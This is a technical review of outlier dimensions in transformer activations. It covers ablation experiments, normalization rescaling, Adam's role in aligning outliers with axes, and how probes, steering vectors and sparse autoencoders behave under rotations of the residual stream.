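In the same year, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) reported nearly the opposite in *BERT Busters*. They picked out coordinates with unusually large LayerNorm gains and offsets in many layers, then set those gains and offsets to zero in every layer at once. BERT-base has two such coordinates, 308 and 381, so this changed 48 of its 110 million weights. Its loss on masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from about 10 to 93. RoBERTa's loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. Disabling the same number of random coordinates left BERT-base's loss at 2.31 and RoBERTa's at 2.00.

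In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment over five training runs. When they removed the two outlier coordinates, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random coordinates had no effect. Removing the outliers also eliminated BERT's usual attention pattern, in which most tokens attend heavily to a few special tokens and punctuation marks.

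Larger models can be just as sensitive. *LLM.int8()* (2022), a paper on 8-bit arithmetic, reports that setting at most seven outlier dimensions to zero before the attention blocks' weight matrices raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, compared with 0.1% for seven random dimensions. Attention also became less focused, with the largest attention weight falling from about 40% to about 20% on average.

Puccetti and colleagues count a coordinate as an outlier dimension only if removing it is also at least five times as damaging to accuracy, so some of the damage they report follows from their definition. Large values are not always the most important. In an experiment on the query, key and value projections, *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a perplexity of 10.97 after replacing outlier channels and 14.04 after replacing the same number of random ones.

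### How far do the designs explain the disagreement?

The number of layers changed explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Kovaleva and colleagues saw almost no disruption when they disabled BERT's two coordinates in only the last layer, where the change can't affect any later layers. Disabling them in the last two layers gave a loss of 2.67, and the loss kept growing as they added earlier layers. Both groups also tested XLNet, which allows a fairly direct comparison. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing one coordinate at the last layer had little effect, while Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling two coordinates in all layers raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4.

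The point of removal also differs. Both groups set LayerNorm's gain and offset to zero, which removes the coordinate after the division. In the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the model then goes straight to its output scores. But BERT normalizes the stream itself after each block, whereas newer models normalize a copy. A zero in one layer of BERT therefore enters the next layer's stream and changes what the next LayerNorm divides by, which happened repeatedly in Kovaleva and colleagues' experiment.

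The two studies also measured effects on different scales. Timkey and van Schijndel plotted each coordinate's effect as a share of the summed effects of all 768. If removing one coordinate changed the predictions ten times as much as removing an average one, its share would be about 10/768, or 1.3%, which looks tiny next to its 97% share of cosine similarity. Kovaleva and colleagues instead compared outliers with typical coordinates, so a tenfold difference would stand out. The two findings are compatible, and Timkey and van Schijndel note that removing a rogue dimension often changes predictions more than removing another coordinate does.

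Removing outlier dimensions late in the network can still do harm, though. Macocco and colleagues zeroed all the last-layer outlier dimensions in eight newer models and measured how often each model still predicted the next word correctly. Accuracy fell from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B and from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama 3 8B, but only from 48.4% to 48.0% in Gemma 9B. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1%. No later block could have spread the damage, because the output matrix comes right after the last layer.

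| Study | What it zeroed | Measured outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timkey and van Schijndel | One coordinate, one of the last four layers | KL divergence | Tiny change in GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | Two coordinates, all layers of BERT-base | Loss on masked words | 2.30 → 4.53 |
| Puccetti and colleagues | The same two coordinates, all layers | Accuracy on sentence pairs | 84.5% → 58.4% |
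| *LLM.int8()* | Up to seven coordinates, before attention | Perplexity | Up 600–1,000% |
| Macocco and colleagues | 4 to 38 coordinates, last layer | Next-word accuracy | Down 0.2 to 19.2 points |

I think this resolves the conflict for XLNet and most of it for BERT. GPT-2 may be less sensitive to losing one coordinate. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled one in a larger GPT-2 by zeroing the weights that write to it, and the loss rose only from 3.0 to 3.2, although disabling six raised perplexity more than 300-fold. The missing experiment would zero the same coordinate before and after the division, at one layer and at all layers.

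Some outcome measures can also miss the damage. Puccetti and colleagues removed two outlier dimensions from an image-recognition transformer. Its accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 98.5% on a task with 10 categories, but from 92.5% to 84.9% on one with 100. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* measures the share of predictions that stay the same when an attacker alters the input. In three small models, that share fell after the researchers zeroed the largest activations, but changed only slightly after they zeroed random ones.

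### A single coordinate that can classify

Another kind of experiment keeps only the outlier dimension. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) trained eight models on five tasks that each had two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. They then searched for the threshold on the highest-variance dimension that best separated the two answers.

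Classifying with this one number was nearly as accurate as using the full model for GPT-2. Its accuracy was 91.69% on film reviews, compared with 91.77% for the full model, and averaged 79.7% across the five tasks, compared with 81.9%. It did much worse in BERT (69.4% against 83.6%) and RoBERTa (71.2% against 88.2%). Even in BERT, another outlier dimension could sometimes nearly match the full model. The one with the fifth-highest variance came within 0.6% of it on a question-answering task.

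An outlier dimension can hold the information a task needs. The model might still work without it, because other coordinates may hold the same information, but Rudman and colleagues did not test this by removing the dimension. They also tested the models after training them on each task, and that training may have put the answer into that coordinate. The result is still a problem for anyone who deletes outlier dimensions as noise, because deletion would destroy a classification based on that coordinate, while standardizing would leave it intact.

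### How an outlier changes the size of everything else

A coordinate can matter even if no weight matrix reads it, because it contributes to the number that RMSNorm divides by. Take a vector with 99 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 30. Its root-mean-square size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{99\cdot 1^2 + 30^2}{100}} \approx 3.16$$

so after the division each ordinary coordinate has size 0.32. If we zero the outlier before the normalization, the root-mean-square size drops to 0.995 and the ordinary coordinates come out at about 1.005. The next weight matrix now receives them more than three times as large, although nobody touched them. If we zero the outlier after the division, they stay at 0.32, and only the outlier's own value of 9.5 disappears.

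Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that this is the main function of outlier dimensions, and call it outlier-driven rescaling. Their best clue is that in one of their models nearly all the gains are close to 1, but the gain on the outlier, dimension 304, gets as low as 0.004. In the example above, a gain of 0.004 would shrink the outlier from 9.5 to 0.04, about an eighth of an ordinary coordinate. The outlier would still keep the other 99 coordinates at 0.32 while contributing almost nothing itself.

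More generally, let *r* be the part of the vector without the outlier and *o* the outlier's value. After the division, the ordinary part has length

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\|r\|}{\sqrt{\|r\|^2 + o^2}}$$

which falls as *o* grows. A model can therefore turn the ordinary part up or down by changing one number. Qiu and colleagues prove a related upper bound on the length of the whole normalized vector, given small gains on the outliers.

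Zeroing such a coordinate after the division has little effect, but zeroing it before the division may have a large one. Even then, the size of the effect can depend on how it is measured. At the final normalization, multiplying the ordinary coordinates by 3.18 multiplies the differences between the logits by the same factor. If there are only two possible tokens and their logits differ by 1, the model gives the more likely token a probability of 0.73. Multiplying that difference by 3.18 raises the probability to 0.96. The top prediction is the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the KL divergence between the original and new distributions is 0.31.

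### Training models that do not need outliers

If models use outliers to rescale their activations, blocking outliers during training should hurt performance, and a model with another way to rescale should produce fewer outliers. Qiu and colleagues tested both predictions by training versions of a 2-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens.

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
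|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clip activations at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clip at 100 or 10 | – | Training failed |
| Replace normalization with a function of each coordinate alone | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clip at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and learned multipliers before normalization | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and gated normalization | 430 | 1.951 |

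Gated attention lets the model scale down an attention block's output, so it no longer needs to concentrate attention on the first token. This removes most massive activations but leaves the outlier dimensions. Gated normalization adds a small network after RMSNorm that multiplies each coordinate by a number between 0 and 1, so the model can directly control the size of the normalized output.

Clipping at 10 made training fail in the ordinary model but raised the loss by only 0.003 once attention had a gate. Most of the instability therefore came from interfering with massive activations and the attention they receive, and outlier dimensions contributed much less. With gates on both attention and normalization, the largest activation fell from 6,000 to 430 and the loss improved. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model, adding gated normalization to gated attention also raised the average score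 on 11 tests from 52.7 to 54.8.

These results support the rescaling hypothesis, but they come from models trained without large outliers. They don't measure how much of the damage from removing outliers in a finished model comes from the changed division. Several of the differences in loss are only a few thousandths, and Qiu and colleagues leave open why training needs the rescaling.

The version with learned multipliers multiplies coordinate *i* by a learned number $\lambda_i$ just before RMSNorm, so a modest value in the stream can act as a large one inside the normalization. A transformer's usual weights cannot compensate for rescaling individual coordinates of the stream, as standardization does, but these extra multipliers could. If every matrix that writes to the stream divided coordinate *i* by $\lambda_i$, and the multipliers reversed this before every normalization, the outputs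 would stay the same. The size of an outlier in the stream therefore depends partly on where the architecture lets the model store that scale.

### A constant or a signal?

Zeroing an outlier dimension replaces a value that is always large with one far outside its usual range. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141, so setting it to zero moves it 18 standard deviations. Ordinary coordinates mostly vary around zero, so zeroing a random one barely changes it. The random controls in these experiments therefore show that outliers are special, but not whether the model needs information from them or just a value close to the usual one.

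When Sun, Chen and colleagues set LLaMA2-7B's massive activations to zero, its perplexity became too large to represent. Replacing the activations with their averages instead left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.94% compared with 68.95%. The model depends on these values being present, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on many more models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

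| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing the outlier values with their average was harmless in all six models, but the effect of setting them to zero ranged from harmless to severely damaging. It varied even between closely related models. Zeroing raised perplexity from 6.88 to 172 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in the 12-billion-parameter version. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to tell in advance which models zeroing would severely damage.

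They computed one set of averages for the first token and another for later tokens with massive activations. The coordinate's average over all tokens would have been small, so using it would have nearly erased the spike.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain why a constant can matter so much. At a token with massive activations, normalization produces nearly the same vector whatever the word is, with a few large entries and the rest close to zero. Attention blocks can then learn to recognize that vector and send spare attention to it. Suppose a token has values of 2,557 and −1,507 in two coordinates and values of size 0.5 in the other 4,094. Normalization shrinks the ordinary coordinates to size 0.011. If we zero the two large values first, the ordinary coordinates have size 1 after normalization, more than ninety times as large, and the attention blocks no longer receive the vector they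 learned to recognize.

An outlier dimension can also matter as a nearly constant input to the next weight matrix. Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer in which one coordinate is large and nearly the same at every token. Deleting it from the input to attention raised perplexity from 15.66 to 448.70, but replacing it with its average over tokens raised perplexity only to 16.89. Most of the harm came through the queries and keys, which determine where attention goes. Deleting the coordinate for those alone gave a perplexity of 280.51, compared with 16.86 for the values alone. They deleted it right before the weight matrices, presumably after the normalization had done its division, so this harm is separate from any effect the outlier has through that division.

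Models that have another way to focus on recent or relevant tokens depend much less on the coordinate. Nazari and colleagues also trained recurrent models, which keep a running summary of the text in which older material fades. In one of these models, the same deletion raised perplexity only from 16.55 to 18.19.

The effect of removing outlier dimensions is less clear in the last layer, where Macocco and colleagues found that they push most models toward common words. When they kept only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B and zeroed the other 5,084, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts. When they zeroed only the outliers, the number of different predictions rose from 7,504 in the unmodified model to 11,116. Constant values would be enough to produce a steady preference for common words, and they found that the other dimensions can outweigh this preference when a rarer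 word fits the context. But the outliers' values also vary with how common the predicted word is. Replacing the values with their averages would show how much that variation matters, but they didn't try this.

BERT behaves differently again. Puccetti and colleagues found that it predicts common words *more* often after losing its outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from BERT's design or from how each group chose its outliers. Word frequency does seem to be part of the cause in BERT. When Puccetti and colleagues trained a smaller BERT on text in which they had swapped many common tokens for rare ones, removing its most damaging outlier cost 2.4 points of accuracy, compared with 12.7 in a model trained on normal text. (The altered text also made the model worse overall, which may account for some of the difference.)

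BERT can learn to do without its outlier dimensions. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both of them before training BERT on a task, its scores were only 0.7 to 2.9 points below the usual ones. Disabling them after that training lowered the scores by 8.6 to 44.1 points.

### What each treatment throws away

Suppose an outlier dimension has the values 28, 30, 30 and 32 at four tokens, and each token has 99 other coordinates of size 1. The table shows several treatments of the outlier dimension alone. The last column gives the size each other coordinate would have if we then ran RMSNorm on the altered vector.

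| Treatment | Outlier's values | Ordinary coordinate after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28, 30, 30, 32 | 0.30 to 0.34 |
| Set to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.005 |
| Set to average | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0.32 |
| Clip at 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.71 |
| Standardize | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | 0.995 to 1.005 |

Zeroing discards both the constant and the variation. Setting the value to its average keeps only the constant, while standardization keeps only the variation. Standardization therefore removes the part that the models mostly depended on in the experiments with averages. But a constant shared by all tokens doesn't help distinguish them, so a researcher comparing tokens within one layer has good reason to subtract it. Standardization is also reversible, unlike the other two treatments.

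The effect of clipping depends on where the limits are. A limit of 10 removes all the variation here because every value exceeds it. Chakraborty and colleagues set their limits relative to each coordinate, pulling in values more than three standard deviations from its mean in the five coordinates with the highest variance. Those five held about 19% of the total variance on average, and up to 31% in one model. But if a coordinate's values follow a normal distribution, this clipping keeps 99.5% of its variance, however large that variance is, and mostly affects rare spikes. Their model rankings held up under this check, but that is weak evidence that consistently large coordinates had no influence on the rankings.

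### Removing outliers from a saved copy

Deleting coordinates from saved activations does not harm the model, but it limits what a researcher can conclude. A similarity score computed without the outlier dimensions misses any difference that lies only in them, such as whether a token carries the constant that attracts attention or how strongly a model favors common words.

Deleting the outlier can also hide differences in how the model treats the remaining coordinates. Suppose two tokens agree in all 99 ordinary coordinates, but the outlier is 30 for the first and 10 for the second. After deletion, their cosine similarity is 1 and the distance between them is 0. Yet the next block receives the ordinary coordinates at size 0.32 for the first token and 0.71 for the second.

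Saving the activations after the normalization avoids part of this problem. By then the division has rescaled the ordinary coordinates, so a distance computed from them still reflects the outlier even if the researcher deletes it afterward. Cosine similarity would still be 1, because it ignores length.

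## Which claims about coordinates and features survive a rotation?

A claim about a direction in the residual stream survives a rotation because we can rotate the direction along with the activations, but a claim about a numbered coordinate generally doesn't. Suppose coordinate 17 is large whenever a token names an animal. A rotated copy of the model with identical outputs still has a direction along which the activations for animal names are large, but that direction will usually mix many coordinates. Feed-forward neurons are different because the nonlinearity fixes their axes. Nothing comparable fixes the axes of the residual stream, yet trained transformers put its largest values on single coordinates.

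### Why do outliers sit on single coordinates?

Elhage and colleagues found dozens of outlier coordinates in a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model and tried to find out what caused them. Such outliers would be unexpected if the model's features pointed in random directions, because a large feature would then add only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each coordinate.

To measure the alignment without choosing a threshold, they computed kurtosis across the coordinates of each token's vector and averaged it over many tokens. The entries of a random direction in many dimensions look like independent draws from a bell curve. An activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, and a weighted sum of such draws also follows a bell curve. If the features ignore the axes, kurtosis should therefore be about 3. In the real model it was far higher, and multiplying the same activations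 by a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3. (High kurtosis shows that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that they aren't.)

Elhage and colleagues then tested two possible causes of the outliers. LayerNorm treats coordinates separately when it subtracts the mean and applies its gains, so they trained a model with RMSNorm and a single gain shared by all coordinates. This model performed as well as the original, and its outliers were if anything more extreme.

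The other possible cause was rounding in 16- or 32-bit arithmetic, which might favour keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. Randomly rotating the weights of the trained RMSNorm model raised the loss slightly on average from about 3.02, but by much less than it varies between training runs. Rounding could still matter during training, so two more models were trained with fixed random rotations built in. In the shared-rotation model, every block received the residual stream through the same rotation and wrote back through its inverse. In the independent-rotations model, every connection to the stream had its own rotation.

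| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis of the block inputs, after any built-in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | High | High |
| Shared rotation | About 3 | High |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary one. In the shared-rotation model, the outliers appeared along the basis in which the weights are stored, even though the stream used a different one. In the model with independent rotations, the blocks had no common axes and the outliers nearly vanished. A transformer therefore doesn't need aligned outliers to reach this loss, and they seem to build up only when many blocks share the same axes. Elhage and colleagues suspected, by elimination, that the optimizer, Adam, was the cause, but did not test this directly.

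### How Adam singles out the axes

An optimizer turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent moves the weights by a multiple of the gradient, so if we rotate the problem, the path rotates with it. Adam keeps a running average $m_i$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v_i$ of its square, and changes the weight by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Because the division is separate for each weight, the result depends on the axes. On Adam's first step, $m_i/\sqrt{v_i}$ is just the sign of the gradient. A gradient of (10, 1) therefore gives a step in the direction (1, 1). In coordinates turned by a Hadamard rotation, the same gradient is (7.78, 6.36), and Adam again steps along (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. The two steps differ by 45 degrees, although the problem is the same.

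Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that GPT-2's training slowed by 16% when Adam ran in a randomly rotated version of the model's whole parameter space. That rotation mixes all the weights with one another, so it is much broader than a rotation of the residual stream.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that Adam causes the outliers. In *From Attention to Activation*, they trained small GPT-2 models with different optimizers. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp and about 3 with plain gradient descent. Like Adam, RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by its typical size. But the model trained with plain gradient descent also predicted text worst, so this comparison alone doesn't rule out that outliers come with better training.

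To separate the two explanations, they built OrthoAdam, an optimizer that rotates the gradients and keeps Adam's running averages in the rotated basis, so it no longer favours the axes of the weights. They combined it with a modified attention function that lets a head attend to nothing. Together, these cut kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse. The attention change alone had left the outliers in place, so most of the reduction came from the optimizer. The models were also much easier to quantize. Rounding the weights of a 350-million-parameter model to 4 bits raised its perplexity only from 16.3 to 17.1, whereas the same simple method raised that of the public GPT-2 of that size from 28.8 to 2,435.

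Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier coordinates are an artefact of the optimizer and correspond to no meaningful feature of the text. Their experiments explain why large values land on single coordinates, but I don't think they support the second claim. A model trained with Adam may still come to rely on those values, and removing outlier dimensions from trained models can severely damage them.

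### A fact about the weights and their history

Alignment with the axes is a real property of trained weights but not of the function they compute, since a rotated copy has the same outputs and a kurtosis of about 3.

The coordinates preserve a record of how the model was trained. Sweeney compared models with their fine-tuned descendants by matching coordinates whose activations rise and fall together. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, 96.2% of coordinates matched the coordinate with the same number, and in several pairs of base and instruction-tuned models all of them did. The matches can also identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its true parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at every coordinate, but it matched a sibling of that parent at 91.5% of coordinates and a model from the previous Qwen generation at 0.2%.

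A claim about coordinate 17 can reasonably carry over from a base model to its fine-tuned versions, but not to a model trained from scratch. A developer could remove this correspondence even in a fine-tuned version by folding the normalization gains into the weights and then rotating the weights.

Two copies with the same outputs can also diverge if someone trains them further. Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight. Sweeney points out that reordering coordinates only reorders these averages and flipping signs leaves them unchanged, but a rotation that mixes coordinates would require products of different weights' gradients, which Adam doesn't store. Even if we rotate Adam's saved state as well as we can, training will generally take a different path.

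### How probes, steering vectors and SAEs rotate

Most tools for studying the residual stream are built from directions, and we can rotate them exactly. A linear probe is a column of weights *w* that gives an activation the score *xw*. A steering vector *v* is something researchers add to the activation to change the model's behaviour. If the model's activations become *xQ*, the probe becomes $Q^\top w$ and the steering vector becomes *vQ*:

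$$(xQ)(Q^\top w) = xw, \qquad xQ + vQ = (x+v)\,Q$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the features' directions:

$$f = \phi(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = fW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. We replace $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $Q^\top W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ with $W_{\text{dec}}Q$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ with $b_{\text{dec}}Q$. The rotation cancels in the encoder, so every feature is exactly as active as before, and the reconstruction comes out as $\hat{x}Q$. Its distance from *xQ* equals the old distance between $\hat{x}$ and *x*. Sweeney states this result for reorderings and sign flips, but the proof needs only $QQ^\top = I$, so it holds for every rotation.

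Here is what happens to some common findings:

| Finding in the original model | In the rotated model |
|---|---|
| A probe detects a topic with 90% accuracy | The rotated probe has the same accuracy |
| Adding *v* makes the model more polite | Adding *vQ* has the same effect |
| An SAE feature is active on legal text | The rotated SAE's feature is active on the same text |
| Deleting coordinates 5 and 9 harms the model | Deleting the plane they have become does the same harm |
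| The ten largest coordinates of *v* are these | Generally no corresponding list |
| Coordinate 5 accounts for most of the output | Generally no corresponding coordinate |

The earlier example with activation (10, 1) and weights (1, 1) illustrates the last row. The output is 11, and the first coordinate contributes 10 of it. After a Hadamard rotation the weights are (1.41, 0), so the first coordinate contributes all 11.

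We also have to rotate steering vectors when we rotate the model. In the original coordinates, adding (0, 2) raises the output from 11 to 13. In the rotated model, adding (1.41, −1.41) has the same effect. If we add (0, 2) to the rotated model instead, the output stays at 11, and we might wrongly conclude that the model no longer responds to steering.

### Sweeney's tests and the proposed audits

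Sweeney tested these rules on TinyLlama-1.1B, using steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. Sweeney randomly reordered the model's coordinates and flipped some of their signs, applied the same changes to the vectors, and measured how far each vector shifted the model's preference between two kinds of continuation. For each behaviour, this shift, measured in log-probability per token, changed by less than 0.00003 on average. But the ten largest coordinates of each vector overlapped with the original ten no more than expected by chance. The average overlap was 0.05 coordinates for sentiment and zero for the other two, while two random sets of ten out of 2,048 would share about 0.05.

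Transferring weights to a relabelled model requires the right signs as well as the right order. Sweeney trained a small set of extra weights with which Qwen2.5-1.5B classified the sentiment of film reviews with 94.5% accuracy, then transferred them to a relabelled copy of the model. With the right order and signs, accuracy was 94.4%. With the right order but no sign flips, it was 52.3%, about the same as the 52.5% that the model scored without the extra weights.

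Sweeney proposes auditing published lists of coordinates with the same procedure. When coordinates were ranked by gradient times activation, the top ten in four models had no overlap at first and agreed completely after the labels were mapped back.

This audit is limited because it only reorders coordinates and flips signs. It can detect when people treat coordinate numbers as permanent names, but testing whether the axes have any special meaning requires a rotation that mixes them. Sweeney proves that reorderings and sign flips are the only rotations that turn every deletion of coordinates into another deletion of coordinates. Under any other rotation, at least some claims about deleting coordinates must therefore become claims about directions.

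### Do the signs of single coordinates carry meaning?

We need this stricter test for the claim in Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* that each coordinate works as an independent switch. According to the paper, a coordinate's sign encodes content, its magnitude encodes confidence, and researchers can find features by counting signs, without training an SAE or a probe.

The method runs each token in the vocabulary through the model by itself and saves the activations at one layer. For a category such as animals, it uses 50 example tokens to find coordinates whose sign separates those tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. It scores any other token by the fraction of those coordinates that have the expected sign. Nalagatla measures success by AUC, the chance that a random member of the category scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Across 175 categories and four language models,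 the average AUC was between 0.975 and 0.993. Flipping the signs of a category's coordinates during a run also made the model much less likely to produce words from that category.

These results show that the signs contain a lot of information. But signs would contain a lot of information in a random basis too. Suppose two vectors are separated by an angle $\theta$. A random axis gives them opposite signs only if the plane perpendicular to it passes between them, so

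$$P(\text{same sign}) = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

Two vectors at 60 degrees agree on about 67% of signs, and two at right angles agree on 50%. With 2,560 coordinates, as in two of the models, these percentages vary by chance by only about one point. The share of matching signs is therefore a good estimate of the angle between two vectors in almost any basis. Tokens from one category probably point in similar directions.

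The same reasoning applies to predicting the next token from signs alone. When Nalagatla replaced every magnitude in the final activation with 1, the model's original top choice stayed among the top five for 60% to 93% of prompts. If a vector's entries follow a bell curve, its cosine with its own signs is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, so signs preserve most of the direction. Outliers lower the cosine, which is only 0.41 for a vector with 99 entries of 1 and one of 30. A random rotation might therefore make signs more informative than they are in the model's original coordinates.

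A rotation control would not require running the model again. We would multiply the saved activations by a random orthogonal matrix, choose the coordinates for each category again, and recompute the AUC. If the AUC stayed near 0.98, the signs would be a compact summary of directions, and the original axes would have no special role. If it fell sharply, the categories would be aligned with the model's original axes.

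Nalagatla reports no such control. The published controls use untrained models, shuffled weights, scrambled signs, random coordinates and random groups of tokens. In untrained models, the best single coordinate had an average AUC of 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 after training. The difference shows that training creates the categories, but not that it aligns them with the axes.

Two of the arguments for alignment are also weaker than they look. Pairs of coordinate signs share almost no information, but that would be true of most pairs in a random basis too. The weights of the probe Nalagatla trained for each category nearly always had the same signs as the category's coordinates, which we would expect in any basis. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the features found without labels use about 900 of the 2,560 coordinates each, so they look more like ordinary directions than individual coordinates.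 Nalagatla's more modest conclusion, that the standard coordinates are good enough for detecting categories, doesn't depend on these arguments. The same random-basis control would be useful for Rudman and colleagues' finding that one outlier dimension can classify text, although some alignment is more likely there because they chose a single high-variance coordinate.

### SAEs from one training run applied to another

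So far we have chosen the rotation ourselves. Two models trained from different random starting points may also use different bases, and then we have to estimate the rotation between them. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) estimated such rotations for a toy model with 104,000 parameters, trained to track nested brackets, and for nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters.

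An SAE trained on one Pythia run was useless on another in most layers. McCann measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. On the other runs, it ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and was negative from the third block onward. McCann then ran the two models on the same text and found the rotation that best mapped one set of activations onto the other. Applying the same SAE after that rotation raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

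The recovery is striking, but reconstruction is an easy test to pass. In the toy model, McCann also gave the SAE random noise with the same means and covariances as the real activations, and the SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance. For the rotated activations, it explained 98% to 99%. Much of the recovery may therefore come from aligning the largest principal components, whether or not the two models have the same features.

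A better test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two models rose from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features reached a correlation of 0.5. A rotation accounts for much, but far from all, of the difference between the runs.

McCann also makes the stronger claim that the rotation between two runs is indistinguishable from a random one. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence about Adam. If both runs put outliers on single coordinates, the best rotation should map the outlier axes of one model to those of the other, which a random rotation wouldn't do.

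The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because a few aligned coordinates barely affect these statistics. McCann measures the distance between two matrices as the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. The fitted rotations were on average 29.6 away from the nearest reordering of the 512 coordinates, about the same as a random rotation would be. If five coordinates in one model corresponded exactly to five in the other, that distance would fall only to about 29.5. McCann also centred the activations before fitting, which removes the constant part of an outlier. Computing the kurtosis of each run would be a more sensitive check.

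Another result does not fit a random rotation. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each run and compared the decoder directions without rotating them, the best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders use a rotated basis, but decoder directions rotate with the activations too. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, even the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions should have a cosine below 0.2. The SAEs may have started from the same random weights, with many features hardly moving during training, but someone would have to check.

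Both models are also tiny by current standards, and a rotation fit poorly in a comparison of larger ones. Sweeney fitted a rotation between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B that explained only 14.6% of the variance in new activations. A general linear map, which can also stretch directions, explained 46.7%. These two models differ in more than their random starting points, so the result doesn't refute McCann, but it suggests that some pairs of similar models are not the same up to a rotation.

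Fitting a rotation between a model and its fine-tuned descendant can increase error. When Sweeney moved an SAE from Qwen2.5-1.5B to its mathematics version, the normalized error was 0.67 with the coordinates unchanged and 1.12 with a fitted rotation. The two models already shared their coordinates, and fitting the rotation introduced new errors.

### Rotating a trained SAE or training a new one

If we know the rotation, we can transform a trained SAE exactly, apart from rounding. Training a new SAE on the rotated activations doesn't guarantee an exact match, but under the usual training loss, every solution in the original coordinates has an equally good counterpart in the rotated ones. That loss adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on the features' activity, and neither term changes when we rotate the activations and the SAE together.

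But the optimizer may not find that counterpart. With plain gradient descent and a rotated copy of the same starting weights, training would follow the rotated path and end at the rotated SAE. Adam's updates depend on the basis, which is also why it creates outliers, so it would follow a different path and might end at different features. The slowdown that Zhang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 shows that this dependence can be large enough to matter, but they did not train SAEs.

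To measure how much a rotation affects SAEs, we could train several on the original activations and several on the rotated ones, rotate the second group's features back, and compare the two groups. We would need several runs in each basis because two SAEs with different random starting weights may learn different features even in the same coordinates. If the features differed no more between bases than within them, researchers could safely train on a rotated checkpoint.

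Standardizing the activations first makes the problem worse, because the squared error then becomes

$$\sum_i \frac{(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Standardization depends on the coordinates, so the best SAE solutions can change with the basis, whichever optimizer we use. An existing SAE trained on standardized activations can still be used on a rotated model if we undo the rotation before standardizing with the original means and standard deviations.

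## How can activations be compared by their effect on the model's output?

We can compare activations by their effect on the output if we take the scale of each direction from the weights applied to it rather than from how much the activations vary. The simplest way is to apply the model's gains and next weight matrix before comparing. A more general way is to measure how much a small change in an activation changes the model's next-token probabilities. Both methods give the same result for a model and its rotated copy, but the second is accurate only for small changes and differs from token to token.

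### The model's own gains and weights

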